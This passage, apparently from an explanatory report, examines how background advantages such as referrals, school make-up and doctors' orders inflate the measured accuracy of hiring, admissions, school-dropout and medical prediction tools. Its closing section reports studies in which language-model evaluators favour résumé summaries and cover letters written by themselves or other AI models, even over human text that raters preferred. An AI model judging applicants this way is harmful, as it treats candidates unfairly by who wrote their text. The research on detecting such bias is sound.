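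Suppose that employees press the recruiter to answer their friends quickly, so that 60% of referred applicants get a reply within a day and only 20% of the others do. Neither ability nor the recommendation affects replies. If adjusting for the 80%-accurate referral record removed all the confounding, recommended applicants would have no advantage in quick replies. They have an advantage of 13.7 points, which is the remaining referral imbalance of 0.34 times the 40-point difference. The evaluator therefore knows that the 17.8-point gap in passing is too large. Finding no advantage in replies would be weaker evidence that the adjustment had worked. Cinelli and Hazlett caution that passing a placebo test does not prove the absence of hidden confounders, and an outcome that the hidden advantage barely affects would always show little or no gap.

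*Proximal causal inference* uses two imperfect proxies for the hidden advantage to remove its influence. The firm's two proxies are the faulty record and the quick replies.

| Recorded as referred | Recommended | Pass rate | Quick reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 57.9% | 55.1% |
| Yes | No | 36.2% | 37.3% |
| No | Yes | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| No | No | 21.7% | 21.8% |

Among recommended applicants, those recorded as referred pass 21.3 points more often than those who are not, and get quick replies 22.8 points more often. Since all of these applicants have the same recommendation, only true referral can explain both differences, and each point of difference in quick replies corresponds to about 0.94 points in passing. (The ratio is the same among applicants without a recommendation.) Among applicants recorded as referred, those with a recommendation pass 21.7 points more often than those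 without one, and get quick replies 17.8 points more often. Referral therefore accounts for 17.8 × 0.94, or 16.7 points, of the difference in passing, and the remaining 5 points are attributable to the tool. This calculation doesn't require knowing who was really referred or how accurate the record is.

The calculation depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Mistakes in the record must be unrelated to ability or replies. Both traces must reflect the same hidden advantage, and if there are several advantages, such as a referral and private coaching, the firm needs traces detailed enough to tell them apart. The recommendation must also have no influence on replies. If recruiters answer recommended applicants slightly sooner, so that a recommendation by itself adds 5 points to the rate of quick replies, the result for the tool is 0.3 points instead of 5, and the table would not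 show the error.

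## Follow-up studies: do scores predict better than background facts?

In a follow-up study, evaluators score a group of people and later compare the scores with what happened to them. This comparison alone shows only whether the score predicts the outcome. To learn whether the score adds anything to what an employer, college or school already knew, evaluators also need predictions made without the tool. The studies below differ mostly in how good those predictions are.

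### How to calculate added value

The score's added value is the difference in accuracy, on the same people, between a model that uses only the background facts and one that also uses the score. Ideally, neither model was fitted using these people's outcomes, because an extra variable nearly always seems to help on the data used to fit the model. The results below are for the invented firm with 1,000 applicants.

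| What the model knows | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.62 | 0.056 |
| Referral | 0.70 | 0.164 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.166 |

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. A model that predicts the average for everybody scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The recommendation adds almost nothing to the referral by this measure too.

The small rise in AUC comes from breaking ties. With 375 passes and 625 failures, there are 234,375 pairs of one applicant who passed and one who failed. A model that uses only referrals ties on 98,643 of these pairs, where both applicants have a referral or neither does. The recommendation breaks 38,780 of these ties, 21,920 correctly and 16,860 wrongly. AUC counts a tie as half a success, so the net gain is half the difference, or 2,530 pairs, about 1% of the total.

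How much each predictor appears to add depends heavily on which is entered first. Adding the recommendation to a model that already includes the referral raises the AUC by 0.01, while adding the referral second raises it by 0.09. The two predictors overlap, and any predictive power they share is attributed to the one entered first. A firm that knows about referrals before it buys a tool should enter them first.

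Errors in the referral record inflate the tool's apparent added value. The 80%-accurate record has an AUC of 0.62 alone and 0.67 with the recommendation, so the tool appears to add about 0.04, four times the true figure.

Some evaluations compare a tool with other ways of reading a CV but not with a prediction from background facts. *RecruitBench* (Sood) tests how well AI systems predict which of 1,594 candidates, put forward by professional recruiters for 18 jobs at start-ups, get an interview. Simple keyword methods do little better than guessing. The best system, a language model that also sees similar successful candidates and a profile of the hiring manager, reaches an AUC of 0.685. But this AUC pools all the jobs, and the share of candidates who got an interview ranged from 11.8% for one job to 52.7% for another. A rough calculation from the spread of those shares suggests that ranking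 candidates only by the interview rate of the job they were put forward for would score about 0.64. The language model may hardly have used this information and may instead be good at comparing candidates for the same job. Checking this would require an AUC calculated within each job.

### AI interview scores and jobs a year later

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studies more than 3,000 people in the United States who applied for real jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators in spring 2024. The researchers invited most of them to record answers to five set questions on a commercial interview platform, then used by more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies. The platform's AI tool scored 1,019 finished interviews from the transcripts alone. The tool uses a language model to turn each answer into numbers, then applies a formula fitted to experts'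 ratings of earlier interviews. Four professional recruiters, who did not know about the AI scores, rated the same interviews on the same scale. A separate tool scored the applicants' CVs.

About a year later, the researchers searched for the applicants on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. The main outcome was whether a person had a new employer or a new job title. This largely avoids the selective-labels problem, because the outcome covers the whole labour market and the researchers could see whether low scorers found work elsewhere.

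The table shows how many percentage points more likely a new job or role was for each standard deviation of score. (One standard deviation above the average is roughly the top sixth of applicants.)

| Scores in the model | AI | Recruiters | CV tool | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.2 | | | 0.020 |
| Recruiters | | 3.9 | | 0.006 |
| Recruiters and CV tool | | 3.3 | 5.1 | 0.016 |
| AI and recruiters | 6.8 | 0.9 | | 0.020 |
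| All three | 6.4 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.030 |

The paper's table gives 7.2 points for the AI score alone, but its text gives 9.5. About 44% of the applicants found a new job or role, so the table's figure implies a 51% chance for an applicant whose score was one standard deviation above average and a 37% chance for one whose score was one standard deviation below.

The recruiters' ratings contribute almost nothing once the AI score is in the model. Adding the AI score to the CV and the recruiters' ratings raises R² from 0.016 to 0.030. All these figures are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an R² of 0.020 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58, and all three scores together reach about 0.60. Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI tool predicts success substantially better than recruiters do. The evidence for new jobs is weaker than this suggests, because in the model that includes both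 scores, the difference between them is 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.3, significant only at the 10% level.

Some of the AI score's 7.2 points might come from the applicants' backgrounds. The appendix repeats the analysis while holding constant years of experience, whether the applicant had a job, whether they had a graduate degree, and which of the three jobs they wanted. It does not control for referrals, personal contacts or family income.

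These appendix tables give the AI score in points on its five-point scale instead of in standard deviations, so readers cannot compare them directly with the main results. One standard deviation seems to be about 0.76 of a point, judging by a model reported in both units. (The appendix lists that model as including the controls, but its R², sample size and other slopes match the version without them, so the controls were probably left out.) With this conversion, the AI score's 7.2 points become 7.8 after adjustment. This was an easy test to pass, though, because the four facts predict job changes poorly. Adding them raises R² only from 0.020 to 0.034.

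The four background facts add much more to predictions of seniority, meaning whether the person's latest job title was a senior one. R² rises from 0.014 with the AI score alone to 0.120 when the four facts are added. The effect of one standard deviation of AI score falls from 6.1 points to about 3.7 and is significant only at the 10% level.

The reported slope and standard error imply that adding the score to the four facts raises R² by only about 0.005. When background facts predict the outcome well, they account for much of the score's apparent contribution.

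Nobody recorded the other advantages, but the omitted-variable formula shows how large they would have to be. Suppose a hidden advantage, such as knowing people in the industry, raises the chance of a new job by 30 percentage points. To account for all 7.2 points, it would have to become 24 points more common with each standard deviation increase in AI score, because 30 × 0.24 = 7.2. Referrals at the invented firm are exactly this unbalanced, since recommended applicants are 48 points more likely to have one and the step from "not recommended" to "recommended" spans two standard deviations.

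A tool that reads answers about coping with stress and reaching difficult goals seems unlikely to track a single hidden advantage that closely, so one advantage is unlikely to explain the whole result. Several together could, such as three separate advantages that are each worth 15 points and each 16 points more common per standard deviation of the AI score. Hidden advantages could more easily explain the tool's lead over the recruiters, which is 3.3 points when each score is used alone. A single advantage worth 30 points would account for that lead if it became more common with the AI score than with the recruiters' ratings, by 11 points per standard deviation.

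The AI tool gave women and applicants from under-represented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, which counts against the idea that it simply rewards the groups with the best connections. But Avery and colleagues attribute the recruiters' weaker predictions partly to noise. Recruiters' ratings of the first answer influenced their ratings of the rest, and ratings made late in the day were less predictive. Less noisy scores reflect more of whatever the answers contain, including signs of a good previous employer as well as signs of talent.

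### What referrals do to hiring and retention

Referrals are the best-studied advantage of this kind. Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2013), in *The Facts About Referrals*, used personnel data from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely than others to get an offer and more likely to accept it. The two groups had similar schooling and similar cognitive and other abilities, which the researchers could measure but the firms could not. Yet referred applicants scored higher on the firms' pre-job assessments.

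This last pattern should worry anyone who evaluates a screening tool, because it means that in real firms people with a referral can score higher on an assessment than people without one, even when their underlying skills are about the same. The imbalance in the omitted-variable formula can therefore arise in practice, though its size will differ from one tool to another.

The other half of the formula, the impact, depends heavily on the outcome being measured. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (2015), the published version of the research, found that referred workers were much less likely to quit. They were about as productive as others on most measures, except that referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, also lists lower turnover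 as a benefit, but higher productivity only as a possible one. A vendor that validates its tool against job offers or length of stay is therefore using outcomes that referrals strongly affect. Validating it against output per hour would leave less room for confounding.

Observational comparisons cannot show whether referrals cause people to stay. An experiment by Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) comes closer. A grocery chain introduced referral programmes in randomly chosen stores, which cut attrition by 15%. Referred workers stayed longer than others, but most of the reduction came from workers without a referral, who stayed longer in stores with a programme than in stores without one. The best-supported explanation is that employees value having a say in hiring.

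So part of the advantage can come from the workplace rather than the person. Suppose the applicants a tool favours end up mostly in stores with a referral programme. They will stay longer, and adjusting for whether each was referred will not remove the difference, because people without referrals benefit too. Comparing applicants within the same store would address this. The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about treating "referred" as one fixed quantity, since larger bonuses brought in more referrals of lower quality.

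### The dispute over admissions tests and family income

SAT scores usually improve predictions of first-year college grades when added to high-school grades, though high-school grades tend to be the stronger predictor. American colleges have argued for decades about whether this improvement comes from the SAT measuring readiness for study or the advantages of a comfortable home.

Rothstein (2004), in *College performance predictions and the SAT*, studied first-year grades at the University of California. He argued that most validity studies use methods that rely on unjustifiable assumptions about how students are selected. His own estimate of the SAT's contribution to predicting grades was about 20% smaller than the estimate from those methods. He also found that much of the SAT's predictive power came from its correlation with the demographic make-up of students' high schools. The part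 of the score unrelated to those characteristics predicted grades notably less well than the whole score did.

Sackett and colleagues (2009) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Does Socioeconomic Status Explain the Relationship Between Admissions Tests and Post-Secondary Academic Performance?* Across several large data sets, students' socioeconomic status correlated with their SAT scores at 0.42, but holding status constant lowered the correlation between test scores and college grades only from 0.47 to 0.44.

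The drop is small because status was only weakly related to college grades. The three correlations imply that the correlation between them was only about 0.2. Richer students had higher SAT scores, but they did not get much better grades in college.

Students often do not know exactly what their parents earn, but errors in the recorded measure of status do not seem large enough to explain the disagreement on their own. If only half of the variation in that measure were real, correcting for the errors would lower the adjusted correlation from 0.44 to about 0.40, which is still most of the original 0.47.

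More importantly, the studies differ in what they count as background. Sackett and colleagues controlled for the status of a student's family, while Rothstein looked at the schools. A school's make-up reflects the neighbourhood, the other pupils and probably the teaching, so it can carry information that one family's income leaves out.

The two studies also use different baselines. Sackett and colleagues asked how much of the test's overall correlation with college grades remains after controlling for family status, while Rothstein asked how much the SAT adds to a prediction that also uses high-school grades. Two applicants might both have straight As, one from a school that prepares most of its pupils for college and one from a school that prepares few. If an A means more at the first school, the SAT will help the college tell the applicants apart, but the make-up of their schools would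 provide much the same information. School characteristics can therefore account for a large part of what the SAT adds to high-school grades, even though family status hardly affects the SAT's overall correlation with college grades.

Both results can be true. Sackett's evidence contradicts critics who say that the SAT measures only family income, but a college that relies on the SAT may still favour applicants from advantaged schools, which it might refuse to do if someone proposed it openly.

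At several colleges in the Ivy-Plus group (the Ivy League and four similarly selective universities), SAT and ACT scores strongly predicted the first-year results of students who entered between 2017 and 2023, even among students of the same racial or ethnic and socioeconomic background. The setting probably explains part of the contrast with Rothstein. Nearly all applicants to these colleges have excellent school grades, so grades do little to distinguish them and test scores can add more to the prediction.

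Selection complicates the comparison, and the direction of its effect is hard to determine. A student who gets into a selective college with a low score usually has some other strength. If that strength is academic, the admitted low scorers will do better than low scorers in general, and the test will seem to predict less well than it does. Low scorers admitted as athletes or as children of alumni don't produce this effect. Rothstein's point also still applies, because controlling for a student's own background doesn't show how much of the score reflects the student's high school.

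### Thousands of variables against four

The studies so far compare one score with a few background facts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a harder test, in which 160 research teams built the best models they could. The data came from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many to unmarried parents. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, mostly covering the period from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and "grit", and the household's material hardship, eviction, job loss and job training.

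Each team saw the outcomes for half of the families and made predictions for the rest. The organisers withheld some of the results until the end, so no team could tune its model to them. The best models reached an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with predicting the average for every family, this reduced the typical error by about 11% for hardship and grades and by under 3% for the others.

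The organisers also built a benchmark model from four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. Thousands of additional facts and the most elaborate methods had improved the predictions very little.

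The choice of method seemed to make little difference. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and every team tended to fail on the same families. The errors were largest for the cases that people running a screening programme most want to find: children whose grades were unusually high or low, and families that went through a rare event such as an eviction.

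Salganik and colleagues limit their claim to these outcomes and these data. Government records might allow better predictions. The organisers had also removed all geographic information to protect the families' privacy, so no team could use a child's neighbourhood or school district. In Wisconsin, facts of that kind were very informative.

### School-level facts in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which gave schools a score for each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. The score was based on more than 40 facts about the pupil and their school, including test marks, attendance, discipline, race and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the scores against later graduation records for about 215,000 pupils.

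The system predicted well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk.

This result looks much better than the Fragile Families one partly because it is reported with a different metric. When Perdomo and colleagues trained newer models on the same kind of data, the models had an AUC of 0.86, which means they ranked people usefully, but an R² of only 0.18, which means they left most of the variation unexplained. That R² is close to the best Fragile Families figures for grades and hardship.

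The researchers then tested how much the facts about individual pupils had contributed. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about the school, year group and district, such as average marks, spending per pupil and local incomes. They tried both on about 40,000 pupils neither model had seen. The state's system labels about 11% of pupils high-risk, so they looked at the 11% each model ranked as most at risk. Of the pupils picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-and-district model.

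Of every 100 pupils the full model chose, 39 failed to graduate on time, compared with 32 for the model that used only school-level facts. Choosing at random would have found about 10. The school-level facts therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the improvement over chance, and adding the individual facts found 7 more such pupils in every 100 chosen.

Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and more than 90% of the pupils at those five qualify for free or cheaper school meals. Within a school, marks, race and gender were only weakly related to graduation, so a score based on individual pupils will mostly reflect which schools they attend.

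Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have targeted help just as well by school. That depends on what the help does. If it raises the chance of graduating by 5 points for any pupil not already nearly certain to graduate, then helping 100 pupils chosen by either method produces 5 more graduates. If instead it prevents a fifth of the failures, the full model's choices yield 7.8 more graduates and the school-level choices 6.4. The second assumption is at least as natural for help such as tutoring, and under it the individual facts are useful for choosing whom to help.

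The pupils whom the school-level model selected had better attendance and higher marks than those the full model selected, so they were closer to graduating and might respond more readily to help. Targeting whole schools also permits remedies such as smaller classes. Its main drawback is that it can miss struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of pupils were outside the school-level model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

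Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that, in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, a system built on data from whole schools or districts would be about as reliable and much easier to act on. He and his colleagues warn against assuming the same of places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

Accurate warnings may also have changed little. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores were just on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These pupils have almost the same background, so the label was assigned almost at random. Those labeled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to nearly 12 points. The estimate shrank to 2.4 points when the researchers doubled the range of scores around the cutoff. The label may have helped some pupils, or it may have had no effect.

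About two thirds of districts looked at the scores regularly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that nobody systematically recorded the help schools gave in response, so what the districts did next is mostly unknown.

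## Controlled retests: what is left when the background is held constant

A follow-up study has to accept whatever background advantages people already have. In a controlled retest, researchers choose cases so that the background advantage is no longer correlated with the outcome, or they remove the part of the input that carries it. If accuracy falls, some of the tool's earlier accuracy may have come from the background. But the new cases may also be harder, and the two explanations are often difficult to tell apart.

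### Matching cases on their background

The invented firm could retest its tool by pairing each of the 375 applicants who passed with one who failed and had the same referral status. Only 154 referred applicants failed, so some of them would have to appear more than once. Referrals would then be equally common among passes and failures, and the recommendation's AUC would fall from 0.62 to about 0.52. The tool would still have its 5-point advantage within each group, but an AUC of 0.52 is hard to distinguish from guessing.

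Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, ran a retest of this kind. They trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and it reached an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. Using only the pixels, other models could identify the scanner almost perfectly and predict with an AUC of 0.79 whether the X-ray was a priority order.

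The researchers then built four smaller test sets. Each contained all 207 test images with a fracture and about as many without one. They chose the images without a fracture differently for each set.

| How they chose the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, priority and other hospital facts | 0.52 |

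An evaluator who matched only on age and sex would have found nothing wrong. With full matching, the model did no better than chance (AUC 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Predictions from hospital facts alone had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

The image appeared to add more in a different comparison. When the background included patient facts as well as hospital facts, adding the image raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. That gain did not necessarily come from detecting fractures, because the hospital's records had gaps and the image may have filled some of them, much as the invented tool seemed to add value to a faulty referral record.

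The retest covered one fairly weak model. Only 572 of its training images showed a fracture, and the researchers had shrunk every image to 299 by 299 pixels. When they repeated the matching on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, its AUC stayed at 0.99. Gale's group had twice as many training images, cropped them to the hip joint and kept far more detail. The Australian data also included fewer background facts to match on, so the result shows only that the model did not rely on the facts available.

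Matching also changes which patients without a fracture are included in the test set. The average age was 67 in the randomly chosen test set and 74 in the fully matched one, and older hips may be harder to read whether or not a model uses the background.

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, addressed this problem with two kinds of retest. They first trained text models to use a patient's earlier discharge notes to predict 13 chest X-ray findings, which gave each patient a probability of disease before the X-ray. In the matched retest, they paired each image that showed a finding with an image that did not show it from a patient with nearly the same prior probability.

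The other retest kept every image but gave more weight to cases that were surprising given the patient's notes. If 10% of patients have a condition, a patient who has it counts five times if their notes implied a 2% chance, and one fifth as much as normal if their notes implied a 50% chance. After this weighting, the notes no longer predict the condition, but the mix of low-risk and high-risk patients stays the same.

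Accuracy fell in both retests, and fell further with matching. The matched set is mostly images from higher-risk patients, and the model did worse on such patients in the ordinary test set too, so harder cases probably explain part of the larger drop. The smaller drop, with weighting, is better evidence that the model relies on context. Wang and colleagues still do not rule out difficulty as the cause, because the weighting gives extra influence to high-risk patients who turn out to be healthy.

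### How pooling groups raises the AUC

Researchers can also hold a background fact constant by reporting each group separately. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) does this for a cancer-detection model. Its American data mixed routine screening exams with diagnostic exams, which usually follow a symptom or suspicious finding. The cancer rate was 0.9% in screening exams and 10.2% in diagnostic exams. The model's AUC was 0.861 for screening exams and 0.862 for diagnostic exams, but 0.903 for the two together. Tsue and colleagues call this the "AUC paradox" and describe it as a form of Simpson's paradox.

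For example, suppose 820 women have a screening exam and 20 of them have cancer, while 280 women have a diagnostic exam and 80 of them have cancer. A tool gives 2 points when it detects a suspicious spot, which happens for 80% of women with cancer and 20% of women without it in both types of exam. It adds 1 point if the image looks like a diagnostic exam.

The 100 women with cancer and the 1,000 without make 100,000 pairs, and ties again count half.

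| Woman with cancer had | Woman without cancer had | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening exam | Screening exam | 16,000 | 80% |
| Diagnostic exam | Diagnostic exam | 16,000 | 80% |
| Diagnostic exam | Screening exam | 64,000 | 96% |
| Screening exam | Diagnostic exam | 4,000 | 64% |

The extra point makes no difference when both women had the same type of exam, so the AUC within each group is 0.80. When the exams differ, the point helps if the woman with cancer had the diagnostic exam and hurts if she had the screening exam. Pairs where it helps are 16 times as common as pairs where it hurts, and the pooled AUC is 0.896.

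This inflation requires both a difference in cancer rates and a tool that scores the higher-risk group higher. If 80 of the cancers were in the screening group and 20 in the diagnostic group, the cancer rates would be equal. The extra point would then help in 16,000 pairs and hurt in 16,000, and the pooled AUC would be 0.80 with or without it. With the original split of cancers, a tool that recognised only the type of exam would have an AUC of 0.5 within each group but 0.80 on the pooled data.

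Going by the numbers of exams and cancers in the real test set, about 61% of pairs compare a diagnostic exam with cancer to a screening exam without it, and 5% compare a screening exam with cancer to a diagnostic exam without it. To reach 0.903 overall, the model must have ranked these mixed pairs correctly about 92% of the time.

The 0.861 is the relevant figure for a screening programme, because all its exams are screening exams. Retraining the model on screening exams alone raised this figure to 0.882, but those test exams included only 102 cancers, so the improvement could be due to chance. Pooling exams from two countries also inflated the AUC. An earlier version of the model had an AUC of 0.838 on American screening exams and 0.892 on British ones, but 0.945 on both together, because the British collection had a far higher share of cancers (31.4%) and the model gave British images higher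 scores.

### Models that learn from doctors' actions

The type of scan is only a rough sign of what a doctor suspects. Hospital records contain much more detailed ones, since every test or drug that a doctor orders reflects a judgement about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could perform with little else. They used billing data on 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The model received the first day's charges for each stay, along with demographic and admission details, but no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The table compares its AUC with that of a published model that used full records.

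| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

A doctor's decision to order a test can predict a patient's outcome even when the result does not. A doctor who orders a troponin test, for example, suspects a heart attack. Earlier research that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite found that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual time had lower three-year survival than patients with an abnormal count. Someone had been worried enough about the patients with normal counts to order the test in the middle of the night.

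The results show that doctors' actions are enough to reach much of the accuracy of a full-record model, but not that the full-record model relied on them. Vital signs and test results might predict nearly as well on their own, because doctors respond to them when deciding what to order. The two models also used different patients, and the comparison partly favours the full-record model. It had 24 hours of data from each patient and covered just two hospital systems, while the billing model sometimes had only half an hour of data for patients who arrived late in the evening. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore offer their figures as a baseline that a tool should beat before its maker claims it can guide doctors' decisions about individual patients.

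### Sepsis alerts before treatment begins

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs fast treatment, so an alert is most useful if it comes before the doctor has recognised the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked whether a widely used alert from the records company Epic worked that early. For 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they used the highest score each patient had reached by a given moment, then repeated this for earlier moments. For comparison, they built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders.

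| Scores counted up to | Epic model's AUC | AUC without doctors' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| The time the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| The first sign of treatment, if earlier | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a blood marker of severe illness. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. When only scores from before the first order were counted, the Epic model flagged just 20% of sepsis cases at the hospital's alert threshold, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis.

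Kamran and colleagues suspect that the Epic model relied on doctors' orders, since antibiotics were among its inputs. But the comparison model used no orders and its AUC still fell by 0.09, which suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Having earlier and sparser data may account for much of the Epic model's fall of 0.15.

The final figure of 0.47 is also odd, because patients with sepsis tended to have lower scores than the others. Using each patient's highest score may explain this. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, whereas the others typically stayed 86 hours. If the study counted their whole stay, the others had far longer to reach a high score by chance.

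The choice of cut-off matters because patients often meet the formal criteria late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians, given descriptions of eight real cases, would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model's alert can therefore come several hours before that point and still give the doctor no new information. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients under different workflows. A retest of accuracy cannot confirm or refute that claim, because it is about the effect of using the model.

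Epic has replaced the model with a version that hospitals tune on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, its AUC dropped only from 0.82 to 0.80, while the old version's had dropped to 0.47. The typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the health system.

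This is good evidence that the new version relies on more than doctors' orders. However, the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it left out any case that nobody recognised. Staff could also see the alerts, so an alert may have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second problem by running the new version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, although the same cut-off lowered AUC by at most 0.02 in Wong's health systems. A change in the mix of patients may explain the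 drop to 0.75. With the lactate cut-off, a measure of precision that rises with the share of patients who have sepsis went up from 0.24 to 0.38, as it would if the analysis had dropped many patients who never had a lactate test.

Pooling also inflated the AUC in the same study. Under one of public health officials' definitions of sepsis, the AUC was 0.85 across all 198,494 visits. About two thirds of those visits were by emergency patients who went home, only 6 of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.69 among patients admitted from the emergency department, 0.67 among those admitted directly and 0.60 among those admitted after an operation. These three groups included all but 7 of the 3,881 sepsis cases. The model was much better at separating patients who needed admission from those who did not than at finding sepsis among admitted patients. That may still help emergency department staff before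 they decide whom to admit.

### When a doctor's suspicion is fair evidence

A toolmaker can reply that a doctor's suspicion is real information and that a tool using it will predict better. This defence is sound for some purposes. A hospital forecasting how many nurses it will need tomorrow has no reason to care whether the forecast comes from patients' blood pressure or from their doctors' orders. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models of this kind for planning and staffing. Badgeley and colleagues accept the defence for a tool that diagnoses entirely on its own, because nobody will then count the same information twice by combining it with the tool's score.

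The defence fails when the person reading the score already has that information. Suppose 3% of X-rayed patients have a fracture, and a doctor's suspicion multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the chance to 24%. Suppose a high score from the tool also multiplies the odds by 10, but only because the tool has picked up traces of the doctor's suspicion in the image. If the doctor already suspects a fracture, a high score leaves the chance at 24%. A doctor who treats the score as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 10 again and gets 76%.

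Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who makes this mistake by combining the image score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that allowed for the overlap. AUC depends only on the order in which patients are ranked, so this small difference doesn't measure how accurate the doctor's probability estimates are. A doctor could rank every patient correctly and still estimate each one's chance of a fracture at three times its true value.

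Even a tool that works alone can rely on clinicians' suspicion only if the suspicion comes before the score and its link to the outcome lasts. An alert triggered by an order for antibiotics cannot be the reason for that order. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she fears a serious condition, sees a normal result and stops worrying, while the model still reports a high risk because of the order. If she then orders more tests to find out why, orders no longer indicate what they did in the training data. Patterns learned at one hospital may also fail at another, because a scanner that serves the emergency department in one may serve outpatients in the other.

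### Job applications that differ only in their writer

In hiring, researchers can run a cleaner retest by submitting the same person twice. Two recent studies do this to examine a new background advantage, access to a particular AI writing tool.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés from before AI writing tools became common. Language models wrote a new summary paragraph for each résumé from the rest of its contents, and each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. The study measures bias as how often a model picks its own summary minus how often it picks the human one, so a model with a bias of 82 points picks its own 91% of the time. GPT-4o had a bias of 82 points after adjustment for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The larger models all had biases between 67 and 82 points.

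These features are only proxies for good writing, so some of the bias could be a fair response to better prose. But the three models that Xu and colleagues compared with human raters consistently chose their own summaries even where the raters preferred the human-written ones. That check was small, with three raters per comparison and 30 pairs each.

The term "self-preference" may also be too narrow, because much of the models' preference for their own summaries over human ones may be a preference for AI prose in general. When both summaries came from AI, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points after adjustment, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. No model showed a statistically significant bias towards itself when human ratings served as the standard.

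In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, a candidate was 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen with a summary written by the evaluating model than with one written by a human. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the text reduced its bias from 82 points to 61. Having it vote with two small models that had little bias reduced the bias to 30. The vote is less impressive than it looks, because replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have cut the bias to about 41, though it would also have made the choices worse.

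In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of the models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured model's letters gained an average of 0.45 points and the least favoured model's lost 0.53. Adding the CV reduced the largest average gain to 0.12. By comparison, well-suited and moderately suited candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

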